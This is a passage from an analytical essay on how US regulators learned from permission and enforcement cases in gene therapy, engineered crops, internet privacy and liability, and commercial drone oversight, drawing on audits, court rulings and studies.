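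The rules changed quickly partly because the amendments mostly removed burdens from the scientists who had asked for the changes, which gave the people with the evidence a reason to present it. Someone who suspected an unlisted danger could use the same procedure, but had no large body of laboratory data to submit. The procedure was therefore well suited to identifying unnecessary precautions. Its ability to detect failures was tested less, since none turned up.

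### Gene therapy

By the 1980s doctors hoped to treat inherited diseases by putting working genes into patients. Most planned to deliver the genes with a vector, usually a virus disabled so that it could carry a gene into human cells without multiplying there. The RAC drafted more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for applicants before anyone applied, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). It then reviewed every proposed trial in public. The first proposal it approved, in 1988, had stalled because the researchers were reluctant to hand over safety data that they hoped to publish, and they had to provide the data to get approval.

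By 1995 the RAC had approved 113 trials according to *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a report by an NIH advisory group, or 149 according to Senate testimony by Patterson (2000), who directed the NIH office responsible for the RAC. Both sources say that many of the dangers people had feared at the outset had not materialised. In 1995 NIH stopped requiring RAC approval for trials that raised no new issues. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approvals to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also had to authorise each trial. After public resistance NIH kept the RAC, but took away its power of approval in October 1997.

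In one trial the RAC had approved, University of Pennsylvania researchers wanted to treat a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, using a vector made from an adenovirus, a common cause of colds. Steinbrook, in *The Gelsinger Case*, recounts that the committee voted 12 to 1 for the trial in December 1995, with four abstentions. Some members objected to enrolling adults with mild disease and to infusing the vector directly into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. In 1997 the FDA asked them to go back to the liver, and nobody told the RAC. The FDA reasoned that most of the vector would end up in the liver anyway and that it was safer to keep it from travelling elsewhere.

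Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of the disorder, became the second volunteer to receive the highest dose, on 13 September 1999. He died four days later. FDA inspectors found that his liver function on the day of the infusion had been too poor for him to qualify for the trial. The researchers had not immediately told the FDA about liver damage in earlier volunteers, which was severe enough that they should have paused the trial under their own protocol. They had also been slow to report that monkeys given a dose about fifteen times as high, relative to body weight, had developed liver failure and clotting problems, and that some had died.

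NIH then asked for safety data from everyone who had run a trial with an adenovirus vector. Investigators were supposed to report every serious adverse event to NIH immediately, whether or not they thought the treatment had caused it. The replies described 691 such events over seven years, of which NIH had previously heard of 39, according to the Progress Educational Trust. Researchers had therefore properly reported less than 6% on time, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. NIH later raised the total to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*, so the final rate of under-reporting may differ.

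Gene therapy did not necessarily injure the 652 people in these figures. Many volunteers were already dying of cancer or other diseases. Patterson said that most of the events came from the underlying disease or from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or were known effects of vectors, such as fever. But NIH could work this out only after it had the reports, and California Healthline noted that many of the late ones did not explain why a patient had died. Steinbrook describes a trial at another medical centre that stopped in June 1999, after three of its first six patients died and a seventh became seriously ill. Those patients had terminal cancer, so the vector may not have caused the deaths, but NIH learned of them only after Gelsinger's death.

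One reason so few investigators reported was that the two agencies had different requirements. The FDA required quick reports only of events that were serious, unexpected and associated with the product, while NIH required reports of all serious events, so an investigator could comply with the FDA's rules and still break NIH's. Some investigators also marked their reports to NIH as confidential. Patterson pointed out that the duty to report had not changed when the RAC lost its power of approval, and said the loss excused no one. The NIH advisory group thought researchers had taken the loss to mean that the committee's recommendations were unimportant. Both may be right, if researchers had drawn the conclusion that Almendares and Gilbert expect people to draw from an unenforced rule.

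The division of powers also made the information less useful. Of the two agencies, only the FDA could stop a trial, but the law generally prevented it from publishing what sponsors told it. NIH could publish the reports it received, but it had too few of them. Nobody regularly pooled adverse events from different trials to look for patterns, a job the advisory group called "missing from the oversight process".

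The Pennsylvania trial shows why a regulator that learns through permission cases needs to follow what happens after approval. In 1995 the RAC asked good questions about the trial, including one about the route of infusion that turned out to be relevant to Gelsinger's death. But the researchers ran a different version of the trial from the one the RAC had approved, and four years passed before it found out. It also could not compare its predictions with results, because it was not receiving the results. Better reporting from other trials might not have saved Gelsinger, since most of the late reports concerned patients who had other diseases and received other doses. Prompt reports of liver damage in his own trial might well have saved him, because they should have led to a pause before he enrolled.

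After he died, the agencies learned some things quickly. The dates below come from Steinbrook, the NIH advisory group and the RAC's inquiry, *Assessment of Adenoviral Vector Safety and Toxicity* (2002).

| Step | Time after the death |
| --- | --- |
| NIH warns the committees that oversee gene transfer research | 4 days |
| NIH asks about 70 investigators for safety data | a few weeks |
| The RAC discusses the cause at a public meeting | 3 months |
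| The RAC publishes its full findings in a journal | 2 years 3 months |
| NIH and the FDA open a shared public database of trials and adverse events | 4½ years |
| The researchers and their institutions settle with the Justice Department | 5 years 5 months |

The RAC concluded that the vector had most likely set off a runaway immune reaction. The dose was so large that it filled the available receptors in the liver and spilled into the rest of the body. The committee also suspected that toxicity rose abruptly above some threshold. It therefore considered advising researchers to raise doses in the dangerous range by small fixed amounts instead of multiplying them, as they had been doing. It could not locate the threshold by comparing trials, because laboratories measured their vectors differently. Even within the Pennsylvania trial, batches varied considerably.

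It was just as hard to say how often the failure would occur. More than 1,200 people had taken part in adenovirus trials, and this was the first death directly attributed to gene transfer. One in 1,200 would be a misleading rate, because only two volunteers in this trial had received the top dose and one of them died. But two people are too few to give a reliable rate either.

The settlement added little to what regulators already knew. The University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay $517,496, and neither the institutions nor the researchers accepted the government's allegations. By then, FDA inspections had exposed the breaches of protocol, and scientists in the RAC's inquiry had used data from some 70 other trials to work out why the vector was dangerous. Keeping the scientific inquiry separate from the enforcement case worked fairly well.

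The RAC recommended a central database and common standards for measuring doses. It later had a safety board that met every quarter to look for patterns across trials, which filled the gap the advisory group had found. It is hard to establish whether any of this made patients safer, because no one compared otherwise similar trials with and without the new measures, and vectors and doses changed over the same years.

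In 2013 NIH asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, whether NIH still needed to review individual trials. By then the RAC selected only about a fifth of proposals for public review. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) found that several of the original fears, such as accidentally creating an infectious pathogen or altering patients' sperm or eggs, had not come true. It recommended reviewing a trial only if other bodies could not do so adequately and the trial either used a vector, gene or delivery method new to humans, relied on safety data from an unproven animal or laboratory model, or might have toxic effects that were not widely known. NIH narrowed its reviews, then ended them in 2019, along with the separate requirement to report adverse events to NIH. The FDA kept its own reviews and reporting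 rules.

The Institute's criteria were a sensible way to turn cases into a rule. After hundreds of trials, reviewers could say which features had made a proposal worth discussing and exempt the rest. But criteria based on past cases can miss a new combination of familiar parts. For example, the Gelsinger trial would have been a poor candidate for exemption even though the RAC had seen adenovirus vectors before, because the danger lay in the combination of the vector, a high dose and delivery into the liver. The Institute also valued the RAC as the only body that reviewed these trials in public, and suggested that NIH consider a similar forum for other emerging technologies.

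### Engineered crops

In 1991 NIH stopped overseeing engineered organisms in the open environment, again because the expected risks had not appeared. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) had been issuing permits for field trials of engineered crops since 1987. In 1993 it added a faster route for familiar, lower-risk crops, under which developers notified the department and certified that they would meet set standards. The Federal Aviation Administration later made a similar move from full review to quicker approval for drone exemptions.

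By late 2005 USDA had approved more than 10,600 applications for more than 49,300 field sites, according to its Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Issuance of Genetically Engineered Organism Release Permits* (2005). These sites could have provided a great deal of evidence about how engineered plants behave outdoors. Developers had to submit progress reports with their results, including any harm to the environment. But the auditors found that many submitted them late or never, and that the responsible USDA agency, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), did not always follow up.

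APHIS often did not know where the crops were. In some cases it knew only the state and county of a planned trial, and it did not always find out whether anyone had planted it. Most trials used the notification route, under which APHIS did not read developers' containment plans before the trials began. If a site was selected for inspection, its developer could describe the plan orally.

The auditors visited 91 sites in 22 states. They noted relatively few violations but found 11 that were missing from APHIS's database of infractions, even though staff had received reports of them or could have identified them from information they already had. APHIS had acted on one of the 11. Two large harvests of crops engineered to make drugs had sat at trial sites for over a year without the agency's knowledge. At another site, a company had grown a drug-producing crop in 2002. The field should have lain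 fallow the following season to keep leftover plants out of the food supply, but the company's partner planted soybeans there. Inspectors had skipped their visits, and the auditors discovered the soybeans themselves, according to a passage from the audit reprinted in Salon (2007).

APHIS accepted most of the 28 recommendations and had finished or begun work on 23. It refused to collect every containment plan in advance because it thought its performance standards already protected American agriculture. The auditors replied that this amounted to letting developers certify themselves. Years later, the USDA Office of Inspector General reviewed the subject again and found that APHIS had still not made three corrections it had agreed to and still lacked adequate controls over the location of trials.

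Two contamination cases showed who did find escaped crops. The first involved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize that the Environmental Protection Agency had approved in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because its protein had some features of an allergen. In September 2000 a private laboratory testing supermarket taco shells for a coalition of campaign groups found StarLink DNA in them. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that the protein was responsible. The episode did establish that farmers and grain handlers could not keep feed maize out of human food, though the approval had depended on their doing so.

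The second crop was LibertyLink rice 601, a herbicide-tolerant variety. Its developer had stopped testing it in 2001 without bringing it to market. In January 2006 an export customer of Riceland Foods, a farmers' cooperative, detected engineered material in American rice. Further tests identified the variety, and USDA announced the contamination in August. Its investigators spent more than a year on the case but could not establish how the rice had got into the commercial supply. The field trials had ended at least five years earlier, and the investigators lacked records of who had planted what, and where.

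In both cases someone outside the permit system tested a product that was already on sale. Detection in the marketplace worked, but it depended on luck and on someone having a reason to test. The campaigners were looking for StarLink because they opposed engineered food, and the rice buyer tested because some foreign markets would not accept engineered rice. A plant without organised opponents or worried customers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

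Critics of the programme, including the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group that has repeatedly sued USDA, argue that the lack of known harm therefore proves less than regulators think. Developers who file no progress report do not report damage either, and the agency cannot check for a crop's descendants nearby if it does not know where the crop grew.

But people have been growing and eating these crops on an enormous scale since 1996, far outside any field trial. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies compared disease patterns in the United States and Canada, where engineered food is common, with those in western Europe, where people eat little of it. The committee found no pattern of illness that it could link to engineered food. This comparison does not depend on APHIS's files, so their weakness does not undermine it. The comparison works best for large effects and could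 miss a small or very slow one.

The reply is weaker on the environment. After farmers began planting crops that tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, weeds that also survive it spread widely, and farmers and weed scientists identified the problem in commercial fields. A one-season field trial on a few acres could hardly have revealed it, however carefully APHIS had monitored the site, because the resistance came from spraying the same herbicide over millions of acres for years. Long experience supports the view that most engineered crops are safe to eat, but it also shows that some failures appear only at a larger scale than any permit covers.

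In May 2020 USDA turned its experience into a general rule. The rule exempted plants with certain small genetic changes that conventional breeding could also produce. It also exempted new plants that combined a crop, a trait and a mechanism that USDA had already reviewed, so a review of one developer's plant would also cover later developers' plants with the same combination. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants qualified, and could ask USDA to confirm it if they wished. In December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the whole rule, finding that USDA had not adequately justified the exemptions. The older system of permits and notifications came back into force.

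The European Union has relied on case-by-case approvals for longer. Each engineered crop needs a safety assessment and an authorisation that expires after ten years unless the EU renews it, and the developer must plan how to monitor the crop once it is on sale. The process has been so slow and politically contested that European farmers grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize, so there is little to monitor. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed the terms of a new law for gene-edited plants. It treats plants with a limited number of changes much like conventional ones, except for those that tolerate herbicides or make known insecticides. Unlike the American rule, it requires the authorities to verify that a plant qualifies, list it in a public database and have its seed labelled, so an investigator who later suspects a problem can at least find out which varieties to test.

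## The early internet, 1996 to 2015: settlements, immunity and disclosure laws

American officials wrote strict rules for gene technology before it had hurt anyone, then spent decades loosening them. They took almost the opposite approach to the commercial internet in the 1990s, mostly leaving companies alone and dealing with problems one at a time, because they worried that early rules would stifle a young industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policed privacy by settling with individual companies. Congress shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, ruled on how one broadband provider treated its customers' traffic, and later wrote general rules. California required companies to tell people when someone had obtained their data without permission.

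### GeoCities and the children's privacy rule

The FTC relied on a standard in a 1938 federal statute, which lets it act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost any business. The agency took up online privacy in 1995. At first it encouraged websites to write their own privacy policies, and later it began to punish those that broke them.

The FTC's first internet privacy case concerned GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. Its sign-up form included optional questions about matters such as income and marital status. According to the FTC, GeoCities promised not to release the optional answers without permission, but outside marketers got them anyway. The company also claimed to run a children's club, but volunteers ran it and kept the children's details. In August 1998 GeoCities agreed, without admitting a violation, to post a privacy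 notice, let members have their data deleted, and get parents' consent before collecting information from children aged 12 or under.

The FTC made the order final early in 1999. Commissioner Orson Swindle voted for it but warned that he would not necessarily impose its terms on other websites. Congress had already made one of those terms law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in October 1998, requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

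A general law followed the GeoCities case within ten weeks, but Congress learned little of what it needed from the case. In June 1998 the FTC had reported a survey of 212 children's websites, which found that 89% collected personal information from children and fewer than a tenth gave parents any control over it. The survey showed how common the problem was, which a single settlement could not. The consent requirement didn't originate in the case either, since the GeoCities order had taken it from the industry's own guidelines.

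COPPA required the FTC to write the detailed rule. In June 1999 the agency announced a public workshop on ways to obtain consent, and it issued the rule that October, according to the FTC's *News Releases Concerning Privacy Cases*. The rule took effect in April 2000. Congress had also ordered a review within five years, which the FTC finished in 2006 without changing the rule. The FTC first revised the rule in January 2013, effective that July, to cover photographs, location data and persistent identifiers, which are codes that let advertisers recognise a device over time. It began another review in 2019 and adopted the second revision in January 2025. That revision added biometric data and required separate consent for many disclosures to other companies. It took effect in June 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply.

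The FTC therefore took thirteen years to extend the rule to tracking codes, even though the rule came with a scheduled review. Hurwitz and Manne object to the 2013 revision for different reasons. They argue that the FTC assumed, without showing it, that targeted advertising harms children, and that the cost of getting consent leads websites to make less for children. Later evidence partly supports the second point. In 2019 YouTube settled a COPPA case for $170 million and agreed to stop showing personalised advertisements on videos for children. Economists who compared children's channels with others before and after the change found that children's channels cut their output by more than a tenth. This finding shows a drawback of the rule, but not whether children were better off with less tracking.

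Outsiders also discovered that many websites avoided the consent requirement by banning users under 13, and that children got round the ban by lying about their age. In 2011 danah boyd and colleagues published a survey of about 1,000 American parents. Over half of those with a 12-year-old said the child was on Facebook, and about three quarters of this group had helped create the account. Nobody had to report such evasion to the FTC, so measuring it took a survey, published eleven years after the rule took effect.

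### Settlements as precedent

Congress passed no similar statute for adults, and the FTC would have struggled to write its own rule, so it kept bringing cases. A 1975 law requires the agency to investigate an entire industry and hold hearings with cross-examination before it makes a rule about unfair practices in general. Two lawyers wrote in 2010 that the FTC had not attempted such a rule in 32 years (quoted in Solove and Hartzog, 2014, *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*).

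Solove and Hartzog counted just over 170 FTC privacy complaints since 1997. Companies settled nearly all of them, and only one led to a judicial opinion. A settlement works legally like a contract and binds only the company that signs it. Solove and Hartzog nevertheless argue that the settlements together amount to a common law, the kind of law judges build up decision by decision. The FTC publishes its settlements and rarely contradicts itself, and lawyers study each one closely to advise their clients. The vague duty to keep data reasonably secure has also become more specific, as FTC complaints have faulted companies for storing sensitive data without encryption, keeping it after they needed it, failing to train staff and throwing records into unsecured dumpsters. DFRLab (2024), a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, reached a similar conclusion from 47 cybersecurity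 cases brought between 2002 and 2024.

Hurwitz (2015), in *The FTC's (un)Common Law Approach to Cybersecurity*, replies that common law "is not just suing people". It grows when parties bring marginal cases to neutral judges who hear many of them, but no judge hears a case when the company settles. Semendyai (2016) considers the settlements closer to contracts than to judicial decisions. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, adds that the FTC never explains which facts would have kept a company within the law. Sperry also notes that the early data security orders were nearly identical because they followed the Safeguards Rule, which the FTC had written for financial companies. If so, the remedy in these cases came largely from an advance rule.

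David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring "a close case". They offer this as one reason companies settle, but I think that in one respect it supports Hurwitz's argument more.

In Baker and Mezzetti's model, a court that wants to find the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct should investigate the doubtful cases near the middle. Vladeck says FTC staff brought only cases far from the line. That is a sensible way for an agency with about 46 people in its privacy division to stop bad practices, but such cases reveal little about how much security is enough.

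The cases also publicised known failures more often than they uncovered new ones. The FTC relied on consumers' complaints, press reports and companies' own disclosures to learn of problems. In 2003, for example, it faulted the clothing company Guess for leaving its website open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A hacker magazine had described the technique in 1998. In October 2005, an independent researcher found that Sony BMG's music CDs secretly installed software that made computers easier to attack. The FTC issued its final order against the company twenty months later.

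Solove and Hartzog's evidence that other companies learned from the FTC's settlements comes mostly from privacy lawyers and former FTC officials. It is good evidence that large companies with specialist lawyers paid attention, but a technician at a small laboratory may never have heard of an FTC consent order.

### Wyndham and LabMD

Two companies fought the FTC in court, which gave judges a chance to examine what the settlements had left untested.

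| | Wyndham | LabMD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone first exploits or finds the weakness | April 2008 | February 2008 |
| FTC files its complaint | June 2012 | August 2013 |
| Appeals court rules | August 2015 | June 2018 |
| Time from complaint to ruling | 3 years 2 months | 4 years 10 months |
| Time from first event to ruling | 7 years 4 months | 10 years 4 months |

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009. The law firm Gibson Dunn reports on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015) that the breaches allegedly exposed the payment cards of more than 600,000 customers, and that the FTC blamed missing encryption, missing firewalls and obvious passwords. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required.

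In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a three-judge Third Circuit panel unanimously let the case go ahead. The judges held that Wyndham could reasonably have foreseen that a court might call its security unfair, partly because the FTC had published a guidebook for businesses and had brought a very similar complaint against the payment processor CardSystems. But they agreed with Wyndham, in a passage Hurwitz quotes, that earlier consent orders "were of little use" for working out what the law required, since the companies had admitted nothing and the orders dealt mostly with future conduct. The ruling therefore gave Solove and Hartzog some support on the complaints but very little on the settlements. The judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and Wyndham settled that December, before any court had established which weakness had let the hackers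 in.

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. File-sharing software on an employee's computer had exposed a document with the details of about 9,300 patients. A security firm called Tiversa found the document, offered LabMD its services and, when LabMD declined, gave the information to the FTC. Tiversa also supplied evidence that the document had spread to other computers. At the hearing, a former Tiversa employee testified that the firm had made up this evidence. The FTC's administrative judge believed him and dismissed the case in November 2015, finding no proof that anyone had been harmed or was likely to be.

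Contested cases have an advantage over settlements because they test the evidence. If LabMD had settled, nobody would have cross-examined Tiversa. But the FTC's commissioners reversed the judge's ruling in 2016. Sperry quotes a former commissioner's finding that over nearly twenty years the commissioners had sided with their own staff in every such appeal.

In 2018, years after LabMD had closed, the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against the company without deciding whether its security had been unreasonable. The order required a "reasonably designed" security programme. The judges imagined the FTC complaining in court that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, *x*. One expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs *x*, an equally qualified expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them.

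Neither appeals court ruled on what counts as reasonable security, and their decisions mainly affected the remedies. In 2019 the FTC issued seven orders that named particular safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. *From Reasonable to Particular*, a paper from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that some later orders have also required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Sperry complains that a company can adopt every listed measure and still not know whether it has done enough. *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, suggests that companies could press for clearer answers by commenting on proposed orders before the FTC makes them final.

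The FTC could have used the assessments required by its settlements to test its remedies, but it made poor use of them. Of the 154 settlement orders that Solove and Hartzog examined, 86 had twenty-year terms. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) reports that this is still the standard length for administrative orders. Many of these orders require an outside assessor to check the company every two years. Facebook accepted such checks in a settlement announced in 2011. Its assessor reported that its privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that an app developer had passed millions of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Journalists revealed the full story in 2018, and the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.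 The assessments the FTC had required were not how it eventually learned that the remedy had failed.

Regulators could have learned about a weakness from some cases before anyone exploited it. Stegmaier (2014), in testimony to Congress, noted that the FTC had acted against the phone maker HTC over security flaws without alleging that anyone's data had leaked. A court later made it harder to learn this early when it dismissed the FTC's unfairness claims against D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, because the agency had not identified anyone harmed by the alleged flaws.

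### Lawsuits that Section 230 ended

Congress set a rule on liability for harmful posts when courts had only just begun to consider the question. In 1991 a federal judge treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or should know what the book contains. In 1995 a New York judge treated a rival, Prodigy, like a newspaper, which is liable for everything it prints, because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress removed that incentive in February 1996 by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and protects services that remove material in good faith.

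The statute left open whether a service could still be liable, like the bookshop, once someone had told it about a harmful post. Kenneth Zeran's lawsuit against America Online (AOL) settled the question. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack and gave Zeran's telephone number, though he had nothing to do with the advertisement. He received death threats, and at one point abusive calls came about every two minutes. He told AOL, which removed the first advertisement, but more appeared. In November 1997 a federal appeals court dismissed his claim that AOL had been too slow, ruling that the statute protected the company even after he had complained. Other courts generally followed the decision.

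The ruling limited how much lawsuits could reveal. As Sperry explains, a private plaintiff can demand a defendant's internal records only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and Section 230 cases usually ended at that motion. Had Zeran's case continued, AOL might have had to reveal how many complaints like his it received, how quickly its staff responded, and what it would have cost to stop the same user from posting again. Over many such cases, juries might then have worked out which precautions were reasonable, as Holmes described.

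Defenders of Section 230 reply that the process would have taught services mainly to delete material. The *Zeran* court predicted that a service facing liability after every complaint would remove whatever people complained about. Copyright offers a partial test, because Section 230 doesn't cover it. Under a 1998 law, services that want protection from copyright claims must remove material after a valid notice. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a sample of more than 100 million removal requests, mostly sent to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the work it was supposed to protect, and more than a quarter raised some question about their validity. This supports the defenders' prediction, though automated systems run by copyright owners sent most of the requests, and people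 complaining of threats or defamation might behave differently. The study was possible only because Google and others gave copies of the notices to a public archive, and nobody has a comparable record of the complaints that services could ignore under Section 230.

Defenders also credit the immunity with the growth of review sites, forums and social networks, as Jeff Kosseff does in *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet* (2019). American companies came to dominate these businesses, but they also had a huge home market and plenty of investors, so it's hard to say how much the immunity contributed. The immunity let companies try different ways of moderating, from volunteer editors to automatic filters, without giving plaintiffs a new argument each time. Companies learned a great deal from this, but they could decide how much of it to share.

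Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, and the Supreme Court declined to narrow the immunity in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Plaintiffs have made more progress by suing over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. The parents said the filter had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The company removed the filter the following month.

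Similar claims against social media companies have since brought out the kind of evidence that the older dismissals may have kept hidden. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe a study that Meta, Facebook's owner, began in 2019, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the research and has said that its method was flawed. Meta may be right, since people who know they are giving up Facebook may expect to feel better. But outsiders could not debate the method until a lawsuit forced the company to hand over the records.

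### Comcast and BitTorrent

In early 2007 Robb Topolski, a network engineer, noticed that he could not share old barbershop quartet recordings over his Comcast broadband connection. He was using BitTorrent, a program that lets people download pieces of a file from one another. Topolski recorded the data packets going in and out of his computer and found that something was sending fake "reset" messages, which tell a computer to end a connection. The messages appeared to come from the other user's computer, so each side saw what looked like the other ending the connection.

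Topolski posted his findings online in May 2007. The Associated Press repeated the test that October with a copy of the King James Bible, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, ran its own tests. Comcast first denied blocking BitTorrent, then said that it only delayed some uploads when the network was congested. To check this, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems built a tool that thousands of volunteers ran from home in 2008. It detected blocking in more than half of the tests from Comcast customers. The blocking occurred at all hours, which contradicted Comcast's claim that it acted only during congestion. The tool also detected blocking at Cox, another American provider.

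Users and researchers had therefore found the practice, explained how it worked and measured how often it occurred before the FCC ruled. The FCC's case added an official hearing of Comcast's side and an order to disclose the details of the practice and end it. After that, the technical and legal histories diverged.

| Year | What people learned about the network | What happened in law |
| --- | --- | --- |
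| 2007 | Users and journalists identify the fake resets | Campaign groups complain to the FCC |
| 2008 | Volunteers measure the blocking; Comcast tries out a replacement | FCC orders Comcast to stop (August) |
| 2010 | Comcast engineers publish a technical account of the replacement | Court vacates the order (April); FCC adopts general rules (December) |
| 2014 | | Court strikes down the main rules |
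| 2015–2017 | | FCC adopts stricter rules, then repeals them |
| 2024–2025 | | FCC restores the rules (April 2024); Sixth Circuit strikes them down (January 2025) |

Comcast's replacement system ignored which program a customer was using. When part of the network was close to full, it temporarily gave lower priority to the customers who had recently used the most capacity. In an August 2008 trial in Colorado Springs, this affected an average of 22 out of about 6,000 customers a day. This unusually good evidence about a remedy arrived within about fifteen months of Topolski's post. The FCC was only partly responsible, because Comcast had announced the change in March 2008 and started its trials before the order, but the complaint and the publicity were already putting pressure on the company.

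None of the later court rulings disputed what Topolski had found. The court that vacated the FCC's order in 2010 held that the agency had no legal power to issue it, and the Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling likewise rested on a legal question, how to classify broadband under a telecommunications statute. In August 2025 the groups defending the rules decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review that ruling. Several states, including California, have their own rules. The most durable federal rule was a reporting duty. Since 2011 broadband providers have had to disclose how they manage their networks, even in the years when the FCC let them block traffic.

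### Breach notification

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California state computer holding the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees, who heard about it only weeks later. The legislature responded with a law that took effect in July 2003. It required companies and state agencies to tell Californians when they lost control of their names together with, for instance, their social security numbers. The law didn't prescribe any security measures, but it exempted encrypted data, which gave companies a reason to encrypt.

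In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought their personal information. California was the only state that required such a notice. After officials in other states demanded to know about their own residents, ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more people across the country. The FTC investigated and found that the company had accepted applications from customers whose documents contradicted one another. It announced a settlement in January 2006, less than a year after the notices. The disclosure law had made the breach public, and the FTC's case then showed how it had happened. Stegmaier told Congress in 2014 that the FTC routinely investigated publicly reported incidents.

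Other states copied California, and by 2018 all fifty had a breach notification law. The notices became more useful in 2012, when California began requiring companies to send its attorney general a copy of any notice that went to more than 500 residents. In the first annual count, the attorney general found 131 breaches affecting 2.5 million Californians and concluded that encryption would have protected 1.4 million of them. The FTC filed only 24 privacy complaints of any kind nationwide that year. California's count still missed breaches that companies never noticed or that were too small to report.

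The notices also made it possible to test the laws themselves, because states had adopted them at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, used identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It compared the change in complaints in states that had passed a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. Assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, it estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect.

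The estimate is modest and could be too low, because people who receive a notice may become more likely to complain, and because companies that had to notify Californians often notified everyone, as ChoicePoint eventually did, which also helped people in states without a law. It could also be too high, because states that passed laws early may have been taking other steps against identity theft. The study can't separate the effect of companies improving their security from the effect of people cancelling their cards after a warning. Still, a comparison of outcomes with and without the remedy was published only eight years after the first law, while the FTC's security orders have never had a comparable test.

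California has continued to adjust its breach notification law. The original law required notice "without unreasonable delay", which left companies to judge how long an investigation should take. Since January 2026 they have had 30 days from discovering a breach to give notice, with exceptions for police investigations and for the time needed to establish what happened.

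## Drones, 2012 to 2026: from exemptions and waivers to general rules

A website could open without asking any regulator, so the FTC usually learned of its failures afterwards. Companies that wanted to use drones, however, first needed permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. The FAA allowed almost no commercial drone flights before 2014, because its rules required aircraft to have airworthiness certificates and drones had none. It then approved operators one at a time and later turned some of these permissions into general rules. The FAA had to publish its reasons for each rule, so anyone can check how much it had learned from the permissions.

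### Section 333 exemptions and the 2016 rule

Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 let the government decide that some drones could fly safely without a certificate before general rules existed. In September 2014 the FAA began using this power to grant exemptions to commercial operators. An applicant had to describe its drone and planned flights, list the regulations it wanted to be exempt from, and explain why the flights would not reduce safety. Early applications took up to 215 days. The fullest account of the process is *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General.

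Most applicants wanted to fly by day, below 400 feet, within sight of the operator and away from people and airports. In 2015 the FAA therefore began to issue "summary grants", for which contractors checked each application against a template based on earlier approvals. The FAA granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May, and the total passed 5,500 by the middle of 2016. In terms of Baker and Mezzetti's model, the FAA had stopped investigating and was deciding by analogy. That was reasonable for simple flights, but reviewers could learn little from later applications that they had not already learned from earlier ones.

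The FAA could still have learned from the flights themselves, because exemption holders had to file monthly reports on their aircraft, locations and incidents. The reports went to the FAA's air traffic branch, which did not routinely analyse them and passed them to the safety branch only on request. Four months of one operator's reports showed it flying at night, which its exemption prohibited. An inspector found out only by asking for the reports after someone complained.

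The FAA also did not verify that operators understood the conditions of their exemptions. One operator flew a mile from a major airport and then told inspectors that he had not read and understood his exemption. The FAA often didn't know where operators were flying. Its records held only a mailing address, which sometimes belonged to the lawyer who had filed the application, and one operator flew in 12 places across six states in one month. American officials had similar trouble locating field trials of engineered crops.

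The exemptions can't have contributed much to the design of the first general rule for small commercial drones. The FAA proposed that rule in February 2015, only five months after granting its first exemptions and before granting most of the others. It published the final version, known as Part 107, in June 2016.

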